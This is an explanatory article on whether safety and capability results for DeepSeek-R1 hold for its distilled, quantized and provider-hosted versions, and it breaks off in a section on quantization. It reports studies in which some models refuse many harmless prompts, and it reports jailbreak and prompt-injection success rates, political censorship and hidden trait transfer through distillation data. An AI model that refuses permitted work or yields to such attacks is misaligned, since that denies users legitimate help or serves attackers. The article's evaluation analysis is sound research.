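# Do evaluation results carry over to distilled, quantized and third-party-hosted versions of a model?

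## Why one model name covers many versions

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. In the model card, the description published with the download, DeepSeek gives its size as 671 billion parameters and compares its benchmark scores with those of OpenAI's o1. The card also introduces six much smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with R1 in their names. DeepSeek made these by distillation, which here meant further training existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had generated.

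Others soon added their own versions. Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1 GGUF* contains copies of the full model with most weights rounded to roughly 1.6 to 2.5 bits each, which reduces the download to between 131 and 212 gigabytes. R1 is also available from providers, companies that run models on their own servers and sell access to them. For *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 29 providers in late 2025 and found 23 listed under the single entry "DeepSeek-V3/R1" (V3 is the model from which DeepSeek built R1). DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-R1* is labeled "fp4", a 4-bit number format.

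In Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, the name "deepseek-r1" fetches a 5.2-gigabyte file containing an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled onto Qwen3. In LM Studio, a similar program, *deepseek-r1* is also a distilled model. The full model has a separate Ollama tag and takes up 404 gigabytes, or a little under five bits per weight, so even the "671b" download is quantized. The tags also change. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* that in May 2025 the tag for the 8-billion version fetched a 4-bit copy of the Qwen3-based model, when a week earlier it had fetched a Llama-based one.

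The model behind a name also changes on DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists the models developers received when they requested "deepseek-reasoner" through its API. The name first referred to R1, then to R1-0528 from 28 May 2025, then to four successive V3.1 and V3.2 models, and from April 2026 to V4-Flash, with the name's retirement planned for July. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that R1-0528 has the same architecture and size as the original R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek changed only the later stages of training, yet the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by almost ten points, from 71.5 to 81.0 per cent. A GPQA result cited for "DeepSeek-R1" without a date could therefore refer to either version.

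An evaluation tests one of these versions, usually the full-size release that the developer names and describes. Most people who run a model at home, and many who buy access from a provider, use a different one.

### How a model produces text and what a test measures

A language model is a very large formula, and the weights are the numbers in it that training has adjusted. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output y, given an input x, is therefore a product of the separate steps:

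P(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model generates each token based on all the earlier ones, so a small change in its weights can alter the rest of the output. If the two most probable next tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny change can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different text. The new text usually means much the same, but sometimes it leads to a different answer.

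A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by giving it a fixed set of problems and scoring its outputs, either against known answers or by running the code it wrote. DeepSeek gives R1 a score of 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. That figure is the average share of correct answers across 64 responses to each problem. The score depends on the procedure. One of the distilled models, with 32 billion parameters, scores 72.6 per cent by this method and 83.3 per cent when only the most common of the 64 answers is scored.

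A safeguard evaluation measures what a model refuses or resists. The tester sends it harmful requests, often with tricks meant to get around its training, and records the share it declines, called the refusal rate. Refusals can come from the model's weights or from a separate program that a company runs to check what goes in and comes out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that scores responses for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Its scores were part of the reward in R1's last stage of training. A person who downloads R1's weights gets whatever R1 learned from that training, but not any separate checking program.

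### The layers between a test result and a user

Five layers determine what a user sees, and a change in any of them can alter the output. The first is the model's weights. A distilled version of R1 has entirely different and fewer weights, in an architecture that another company designed, so its results are those of a new model trained on R1's text.

Quantization lowers a model's numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. The weights are still recognisably the flagship's, but almost every one has a small rounding error. Software can also round the intermediate results it keeps in memory while generating, as Unsloth's sample command does, so a file's label does not reflect all of the rounding.

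Versions can also differ in their chat template and serving software. The template turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with special markers between the user's turns and the model's. The serving software, such as vLLM or SGLang, loads the weights and generates text. Unsloth tells its users not to forget the markers. DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes skipped its reasoning, which could hurt its performance, and advised people who run it to force each output to begin with the marker that opens the reasoning. A host that overlooks this advice may get worse answers even with the correct weights.

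Sampling settings determine how the program picks a token from the probabilities. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and at zero the program always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.6 for R1 and warns of endless repetition or incoherent text outside the range 0.5 to 0.7. Its benchmark runs also used a "top-p" of 0.95, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. Unsloth recommends a different cut-off, especially for its smallest copy, to exclude very improbable tokens.

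The outermost layer is the system prompt (a standing instruction that the host places before the conversation) and any filters. DeepSeek advised against using a system prompt with the January R1 but reversed this for R1-0528. The newer model card, as reproduced by the provider FriendliAI, shows the prompt DeepSeek uses in its own app, which has one line with the assistant's name and maker and another with the date. In November 2026 DeepSeek added an optional safety check that developers can turn on without changing the model. When it is on, DeepSeek's service reviews both input and output and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk.

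| Layer | Distilled model | Quantized copy | Another provider's endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New, and fewer | The flagship's, with rounding errors | Normally the flagship's |
| Numerical precision | Often lower, in a further step | Lower | Varies by provider |
| Template and serving software | Slightly altered by the developer, then up to the host | Up to the host, often a program for home use | Up to the provider |
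| Sampling settings | Up to the host or user | Up to the host or user | Provider's defaults and limits |
| System prompt and filters | Up to the host | Up to the host | Up to the provider |

An endpoint is one provider's offering of one model. In Artificial Analysis's listing of R1-0528 endpoints, the provider Nebius appears twice, once by name alone and once as "Nebius Fast, FP4". Differences like this can show up in scores. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, relays a test in which one OpenAI open-weight model scored higher on the same mathematics exam at some providers than at others.

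These changes also combine. Ollama's default "deepseek-r1" is a distilled model, quantized to 4 bits, that runs with Ollama's template and settings and without DeepSeek's filters. The model, precision, template, settings and filters may all differ from those in DeepSeek's published tests, and a user cannot tell from a bad answer alone which of them caused it.

### When a result carries over

The question has a simple formal version. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the tested version, with all its layers, produces output y for input x, and let Q(y|x) be the same for the version in use. If a filter replaces an answer with a refusal notice, that notice counts as the output. An evaluation assigns each output a score s(x, y), for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reports the average:

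M(P) = the mean, over the test inputs x, of Σ P(y|x) · s(x, y), summed over all outputs y

M(Q) is the same quantity for the version in use. The result carries over when |M(P) − M(Q)| ≤ δ, where δ is a margin stated in advance. Without a margin, the claim that a score "holds" for another version has no definite meaning.

This is a weaker requirement than identity. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also compares two distributions, but it tests whether the distribution of the model a provider serves is equal to that of the model it promises. Equality is the right standard for checking whether a provider is honest, but practically every rounded copy would fail it, including copies whose scores are indistinguishable from the original's.

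The choice of margin can change whether a result counts as carrying over. By DeepSeek's own figures, the largest distilled model, with 70 billion parameters, trails R1 by 2.8 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems, 6.3 on GPQA, 8.4 on a programming test and 9.8 on AIME 2024. One of these four results carries over with a margin of five points, and all four do with a margin of ten. For safeguards, a one-sided margin often makes more sense, because a fall in the refusal rate for harmful requests is a concern and a rise rarely is.

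### Scores, answers and rare behaviour

Even when the total score carries over to another version of a model, the answers to individual questions can change, and so can rare behaviour that the test never triggered.

Take ten multiple-choice questions, and let the flagship and a rounded copy answer all of them:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
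| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | A | D | B | C | A | D |
| Flagship | B | D | A | C | A | D | C | A | B | A |
| Rounded copy | B | D | A | C | A | B | B | D | C | A |

The flagship and the copy each get six of the ten questions right. The flagship answers questions 1 to 6 correctly, and the copy answers 1 to 5 and 7 correctly. But they give different answers to questions 6 to 9. The disagreement rate is the share of test items that two versions answer differently, regardless of their total scores, so here it is 40 per cent.

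Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in real models. When they compressed models from the Llama 2 and Yi families in several ways, accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of the original, but 5 per cent or more of the answers switched between right and wrong. They call these switches flips. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count as flips, so the flip rate in the table would be 20 per cent, from questions 6 and 7 alone. When they included wrong-to-wrong changes on multiple-choice tests, their figures rose by roughly 20 to 40 per cent.

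The proposed explanation for why gains and losses cancel so closely is that a model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, with a smaller gap between its best and second-best options. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often than right ones, and some of the changed answers become correct. This cancelling was observed in the models tested and is not guaranteed in others.

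The change in score between two versions is the number of wrong-to-right switches minus the number of right-to-wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. Low disagreement therefore guarantees a similar score, because the change can never exceed the disagreement rate, but versions with similar scores can still disagree on many questions. Item-by-item records also reduce the number of questions needed to check whether a difference is within a given margin. Suppose two versions each score about 70 per cent on 500 questions. If the tester has only the two totals and treats them as separate samples, the uncertainty in the difference is nearly six points either way. If the tester compares answers question by question and 5 per cent have flipped, the uncertainty shrinks to about two points.

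A single version of a model can disagree with itself, because sampling can produce different answers from one run to the next and a different batch of simultaneous requests can also change them. A fair comparison between versions subtracts this baseline disagreement. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this kind of baseline for the small decision model it studies. It also cites Blagojevich and Sunderland, who report the effect of rounding as the flips beyond those that a change of software, a restart or a different batch produces by itself.

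Disagreement matters to a company that checked particular answers before relying on them, and to a tester who has established that the flagship refuses a particular request, but someone who wants to know how good a model is on average can mostly ignore it. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests whether disagreement between two rounded copies on a question is a sign that the model is likely to get it wrong.

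Differences in rare behaviour are harder to detect, because a test may be too small for the behaviour to appear. If the flagship gives a dangerous response to one request in 10,000 and the version in use to one in 1,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none from the flagship and a 37 per cent chance of finding none from the other version. In about one comparison out of three, the tests would find none from either, even though the version in use gives dangerous responses ten times as often. At a million requests a day, it would give about 1,000 of them, compared with about 100 from the flagship.

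Measuring the distance between P and Q directly does not solve this. A standard measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and no event can differ in probability by more than that. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, computed it for the next token in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. It predicted well how often the most probable token changed, with a total variation of 0.03 corresponding to a change at about 3 per cent of positions. The study did not cover how changed tokens lead to changed answers. Total variation also puts only a loose limit on changes in rare events. If whole outputs differ by a total variation of 0.01, an average score between 0 and 1 can move by at most 0.01, but a one-in-10,000 response could become a one-in-100 response. Small differences per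 token can also add up over a long output, and DeepSeek let R1 write up to 32,768 tokens per answer in its tests. To learn how often the version in use misbehaves in some rare way, a tester has to test that version with inputs chosen to provoke the behaviour.

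## Distilled models: the R1 versions of Qwen and Llama

A distilled model differs more from the original than a quantized or third-party-hosted version does, yet some researchers have reported results from DeepSeek's six distilled models as results for R1.

### How DeepSeek made the six models

DeepSeek lists six starting models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and two from Meta's Llama family (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct). "Instruct" marks a model that its developer has trained to act as an assistant, which normally includes refusing harmful requests. The other five names refer to base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no such training.

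All six learned from the same 804,745 examples, each a request with a response. Mathematics makes up 49 per cent of them, programming 26 per cent, and general requests such as creative writing and factual questions 22 per cent. Science and logic puzzles make up the rest. The average example is 5,355 tokens long.

These examples were written before R1 was finished, although DeepSeek's short description attributes them to R1. According to DeepSeek's appendix, about 600,000 reasoning examples came from a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the model, partway through R1's training. DeepSeek had this checkpoint answer each question several times, kept only the correct answers, and removed text that mixed languages or was hard to read. The other 200,000 or so examples came partly from V3's own instruction data, and V3 wrote the reasoning for some of them.

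The same examples also went into R1 itself. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the base version of V3, in four steps:

1. supervised training on a small set of carefully edited reasoning examples;
2. reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers;
3. supervised training on the 800,000 examples;
4. more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless responses.

The six students went through only step 3. They skipped step 4, in which DeepSeek used the safety-scoring model described earlier and 12,000 questions about harmlessness. DeepSeek writes that reinforcement learning could have substantially improved the students, but it left that work to other researchers.

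In supervised training, the student sees a request x and a response y of n tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens t = 1 to n

The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token in the response. It depends on the text and the student's probabilities, not on the teacher's weights or size, which is why a 671-billion-parameter model can teach one with 1.5 billion. The loss also covers only the kinds of request in the training set. A student may imitate its teacher closely on mathematics but handle a request for a bomb recipe quite differently, because few or none of the training examples involve such requests.

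### Why they are Qwen and Llama models

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The distilled models are dense, so they use all their weights for every token. They learned their languages and most of their facts from Alibaba's or Meta's training data, then learned from the distillation set to write out a long chain of reasoning and check it before answering. It is therefore more accurate to call them Qwen or Llama models with R1's reasoning style than small versions of R1, and their scores are consistent with that description.

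DeepSeek tested R1 and its six distilled models on the same benchmarks. The figures below are average percentages of correct answers, except in the last column, which gives an estimated rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces. The bottom row shows a model that DeepSeek trained from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using only reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
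|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (flagship) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
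| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | – |

Distilled models score within five points of R1 in four of the 24 percentage comparisons, all on MATH-500. That is the easiest of the benchmarks for these models, and R1 scores close to the maximum on it. On the harder benchmarks, every distilled model scores more than five points below R1, and the smallest scores about 38 points below it on GPQA and 49 on LiveCodeBench.

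All the students saw the same examples, so the differences among them come mostly from DeepSeek's starting models. Size is the most obvious factor, but specialisation also matters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student began as a mathematics model, and it beats the slightly larger Llama student on both mathematics tests while trailing it slightly in programming. Scores on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge of science, rise with size at every step above 8 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion student scores three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME (28.9 against 9.3 per cent) but about half as high on LiveCodeBench.

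The distilled models learned real skill from R1's text. Distillation took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.6 per cent on AIME, while DeepSeek's training of the same starting model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning reached 47.0. It is harder to tell how much the distilled models gained over the ordinary assistants that Alibaba and Meta had released. DeepSeek writes that they surpass their "original instruction-tuned counterparts", but its comparison table uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as baselines instead. The nearest figure it gives is for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an assistant from the generation before the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored 7.9 per cent on AIME against the distilled model's 55.5. Part of this gap must come from the newer Qwen generation.

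One skill test did include R1, Llama 3.3 70B and the version of Llama distilled from R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could trick a simulated victim into giving up sensitive information or running malware, with Llama 3.3 grading their social engineering from 0 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.61, the distilled version 1.96 and R1 2.89, so distillation moved Llama about a quarter of the way to R1's score. The measure is narrow and a Llama model did the grading, but the result does not suggest that the distilled model is a compressed R1.

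### Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

The 70-billion-parameter student is the clearest case for studying safety, because DeepSeek trained it from a model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues compared the two models on several public test sets. GPT-4o judged whether each response was safe, which on most of the tests meant that the response gave no help with the harmful request.

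| Test (number of items) | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled 70B | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses: requests that break laws or company policies (5,694) | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Safe responses: help with cyberattacks (377) | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Safe responses: misuse of a code-running tool (500) | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Safe conversations: phishing (200) | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks (810) | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
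| Successful prompt injections (251) | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Harmless requests fully answered (250) | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.0% |

In the first four rows, the distilled model is less safe than the original, though the size of the gap varies widely. The 27-point drop on the code-running tests and the 7-point drop on the largest test set are far too large to be due to chance. The gap on cyberattack requests could be, since that test has only 377 items, and the phishing result is eight conversations out of 200 against none.

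Zhou and colleagues conclude that the distilled model does worse "consistently in all the safety tests", but their own jailbreak results contradict this. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's training, succeeded about 7.5 percentage points less often against the distilled model. Results were mixed for prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model processes. Direct injections succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time after distillation, compared with 15.8 per cent before, while indirect ones succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time in both cases.

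The results in the table's last column don't fully fit the idea that the distilled model is Llama with a new style. On jailbreaks and prompt injections, it is within two points of R1 and far from Llama. On cyberattack requests, it is much closer to Llama, and on the largest test set it is less safe than either. No simple rule predicts whether a distilled model will resemble its teacher or its base model, so safety results for R1 or Llama 3.3 can't replace testing the distilled model itself.

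The reasoning style may explain some of the change. Zhou and colleagues noticed that models without a reasoning phase usually refuse immediately, whereas the R1 models decide whether to refuse while reasoning. If the reasoning never considers safety, the model doesn't refuse. A Llama model that has learned to begin every response with reasoning has less opportunity to produce the immediate refusal Meta trained into it. The reasoning can also contain harmful content. On the largest test set, 46.0 per cent of the distilled model's final answers were safe, compared with 40.4 per cent of its reasoning. In some cases the model worked out how to carry out the request and then declined to help, but anyone who runs the model can read the reasoning.

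### All six students in Chinese

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), from the telecommunications company China Unicom, tested the whole set of distilled models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They used a Chinese benchmark with two tasks. One uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content. The other measures how often the model refuses risky questions, how often it gives responsible guidance and how often it gives a harmful answer. Each cell below gives the percentage for the ordinary assistant version of a Qwen or Llama model, then the percentage for the distilled version.

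| Student | Recognises risk | Refuses | Responsible guidance | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 49.2 → 47.1 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 44.7 → 50.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 63.3 → 52.7 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
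| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 50.3 → 53.8 | 6.9 → 3.5 |
| Average | 76.2 → 74.0 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 55.6 → 50.7 | 5.6 → 3.1 |

The decline in safety was modest and did not extend to every measure, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as general. The refusal rate barely moved on average, and harmful answers fell by almost half. The clearest loss was in responsible guidance, which fell by 11 to 13 points in each of the three Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The percentages imply a set of 463 risky questions, so harmful answers rose from none to six for the 14-billion model and from none to four for the 32-billion model. On questions about discrimination, however, all six distilled models refused less often and gave responsible guidance less often.

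Zhang and colleagues take their "before" figures from the Instruct versions, which they treat as the models DeepSeek started from, but by DeepSeek's own account five of the six distilled models started from base models. For those five, the comparison is between two models trained from the same base, one by Alibaba or Meta as an assistant and the other by DeepSeek on reasoning examples. The base models had never learned to refuse, so a lower figure for the distilled model means that DeepSeek's examples taught less about safety than the original developer's assistant training did, not that distillation weakened existing refusals.

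Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama pair compares the same model before and after distillation. On the one Chinese test, the distilled model refused slightly more often and its harmful answers fell from 32 to 16 out of 463, whereas most of the English results showed weaker safeguards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had been trained on little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's examples, many of them in Chinese, made up for this.

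### Later studies of safety after distillation

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless instructions made several families of models better at ordinary tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template used in training made the loss of safety worse. The same may have happened to DeepSeek's Llama 70B student, which was trained mostly on mathematics and code. The experiments don't establish this, because they used general instructions and LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The researchers expect the same effect when training changes all the weights, though perhaps of a different size.

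Teaching safety directly through distillation can fail too. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make students resist jailbreaks in many languages by distilling from OpenAI's o1-mini, against which jailbreaks succeeded only 3.1 per cent of the time. The students became easier to jailbreak, and their scores on grade-school mathematics fell. One proposed explanation is that the students copy the wording of the teacher's refusals without learning the process that produces them.

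Distillation can also make a model refuse too much. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models across several kinds of behaviour. The distilled models refused 32.0 per cent of harmless moral questions, against 0.5 per cent for the instruction-tuned models. But in one privacy attack they leaked personal information 49.7 per cent of the time, against 96.5 per cent for the instruction-tuned models. Testing only harmful prompts, or only privacy, would therefore lead to a different conclusion about the same models.

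### Adding safety training to the students

Since the students missed the safety stage of R1's training, the natural remedy is to add one. Zhang and colleagues trained all six, along with R1 itself, on about 50,000 further examples. Some dealt with risks such as discrimination and infringement of rights, and others were reasoning examples to protect the models' skills. For the six students, the average refusal rate rose from 59.4 to 66.9 per cent, responsible guidance rose from 50.7 to 65.9, and harmful answers fell from 3.1 to 1.6. All of these are better than the figures for the ordinary Qwen and Llama assistants. (The text of the paper gives an 18.39-point rise in refusals for all seven models, but its table has a rise from 60.54 to 68.93, which is 8.39 points.)

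The models lost little capability. None dropped more than 3.1 points on MATH-500, 1.8 on GPQA or 4.1 on LiveCodeBench, and the 14-billion-parameter student gained 5 points on GPQA. However, the added examples covered some of the same kinds of risk as the benchmark, which makes a good score on it more likely. Neither of the benchmark's tasks measures how often a model refuses a harmless request.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) suggests that this omission matters. It includes two safety-trained variants of the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the extra training, the model refused 1.6 per cent of harmless prompts, while the variants refused 41.2 and 36.4 per cent. Both variants were better at spotting a harmful goal that a user had split into fragments, but they still did not do so reliably. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a distilled R1 model became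 25.3 per cent safer after training on responses from Qwen3-8B, but training on another family's responses consistently and noticeably damaged the models' reasoning. Training a model on safe responses that it had generated itself left its reasoning intact.

### Tests of a distilled model reported as tests of R1

Just over a week after R1's release, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, began sending it 1,260 unsafe prompts. An automated tool had written three prompts for each combination of 14 kinds of harm, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 screened the responses, and the researchers reviewed by hand those it had marked as unsafe or unclear. They confirmed 151 unsafe responses (12.0 per cent) from "DeepSeek-R1" and 15 (1.2 per cent) from OpenAI's o3-mini. They concluded that DeepSeek-R1 is unsafe compared with OpenAI's latest models.

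Arrieta and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version, which is the distilled Llama. They state the size in both the abstract and the methods, and explain that their hardware could not run anything larger. But the title and conclusions still call the model "DeepSeek-R1", so a reader who remembers only the headline figure will attribute it to the flagship model.

The distilled model's setup also differed from the one DeepSeek recommends. The researchers ran it in Ollama with default settings, reasonably assuming that most users would do the same. The temperature was 0.8, above DeepSeek's recommended range, and each response was limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 in DeepSeek's own tests. They were probably running a quantized copy, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and their graphics card had 48 gigabytes of memory.

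The comparison with o3-mini was also uneven because OpenAI's service blocked 565 of the 1,260 prompts for violating its policies, apparently before they reached the model, and Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe responses. The distilled model had no such filter. Without the blocked prompts, o3-mini's rate of unsafe responses is 15 out of 695, or 2.2 per cent. This is only a rough correction, since the remaining prompts may have been easier to handle safely, but the gap is still wide. The study supports the claim that an unfiltered, locally run Llama distilled from R1's training text gave far more unsafe responses than OpenAI's complete service. It is unknown how R1 itself would have done on the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues' figures don't help to estimate this, since R1 was safer than the distilled model on some of their tests and less safe on others.

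*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), a study of political censorship, makes a similar slip. Its findings appear under the heading "Censorship in DeepSeek-R1", but the text below names the model as "Deepseek-R1-70B". DeepSeek's only R1 model of that size is the distilled Llama, so the findings are about that model.

Ollama's naming makes such mistakes easy, and asking the model what it is doesn't help. In *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's political refusals, one of the distilled models introduces itself as DeepSeek-R1, "independently developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". Its training set included examples in which the assistant describes itself, which probably taught it the name.

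### Political refusals

One of the distilled models responded to a politically sensitive question only by introducing itself as DeepSeek's product. *R1dacted* tested R1 and all six distilled models on 10,030 prompts about subjects that R1 censors. Alibaba and Meta had no reason to train a model to deflect a question this way, so this particular refusal almost certainly came from DeepSeek's training examples.

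Most refusals by a distilled model do not show whether they came from R1 or from the student's original model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a comparison of how models respond to questions about political figures, places Qwen among those that most often write a refusal themselves, with no filter involved. A distilled Qwen that declines to discuss a Chinese politician may therefore have learned this from Alibaba's data. Refusals by the Llama students are also ambiguous, because *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both R1 and Llama 3.1 refuse political content that has little harmful intent. To show that a refusal came through distillation, a tester would have to put the same question to R1, the student and the student's original model, and find that only the original model answers it.

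The form of a refusal can also suggest where it came from. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama usually refused by opening its reasoning, closing it at once and apologising. In a balanced sample of 300 responses, 96 per cent of the refusals had this empty reasoning, though only 60 per cent of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. An ordinary Llama model has no reasoning phase, so the pattern must have come from distillation. It also resembles part of DeepSeek's training set, where simple requests such as greetings had replies with no reasoning before them. A few stock refusals in that format among the general examples would be enough to teach the pattern, though DeepSeek does not describe any.

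Skipping the reasoning doesn't by itself cause a refusal, since the model refused only 3 of 100 questions when the researchers forced it to skip. However, it was more likely to refuse after empty reasoning than after complete reasoning. DeepSeek's advice to make every response open with the reasoning marker could therefore change how often a distilled model refuses political questions, and two people running the same file might see different amounts of censorship depending on whether they follow it.

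### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Everything discussed so far could have passed to the students through text that openly contained it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through text with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, even making cat puns in its answers. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

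The original explanation depends on the teacher and the student having the same starting weights. Suppose both begin at θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ, so that its weights are θ₀ + Δ. For any input x, whatever its subject, the teacher's output differs from the student's by approximately J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference between the two outputs changes the student's weights by

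η · J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is a small positive step size. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, take the inner product of the step with Δ, which comes to η · ‖J(x)Δ‖². This quantity can't be negative. Copying the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student in the teacher's general direction, and the trait can come along with the numbers. The argument fails when the starting weights differ, because the student's J(x) then has no particular relation to the teacher's change. Cloud and colleagues accordingly found no transfer between models with independent starting points.

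By this argument, numbers, code or algebra generated by R1 should not have passed hidden traits to its students. R1 is built on V3-Base and the students on Qwen and Llama models, which differ from V3-Base in architecture, size and training data.

Later work has weakened that reassurance. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that transfer is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, but also cites a 2026 result by Draganov and colleagues that traits can transfer between different models if the requests are varied enough in meaning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, data order, size and architecture of base models, and found that transfer requires none of these to match. DeepSeek's training set includes some 178,000 general requests alongside mathematics and code,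 so it comes closer to the conditions for transfer between families than lists of numbers do.

It is uncertain how strong such an effect would be in R1's students. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which DeepSeek does not mention in its description of how it trained the students. If the attribution is right, hidden traits are a smaller worry for these six models than for the many later ones that hobbyists and companies make with LoRA. R1 and its students had different starting points, which makes hidden transfer less likely but does not rule it out. Filtering the training text for visible signs of a trait would not rule it out either, since the numbers that passed on traits in the original experiment contained no such signs.

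## Quantization: what rounding the weights does to answers and scores

How well the flagship's results carry over to a quantized copy depends mostly on the size of the rounding errors and on how often the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely.

### Rounding a group of weights

Developers usually work with 16-bit weights. Plain 4-bit rounding splits them into groups, often of 32 or 128 neighbouring weights, and gives each group its own 2⁴ = 16 levels. *One Model, Two Precisions*, an Intel study of small Qwen models, uses this rule for a weight w stored in b bits:

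s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

q = (w − min) / s, rounded to the nearest whole number

rounded weight = min + q · s

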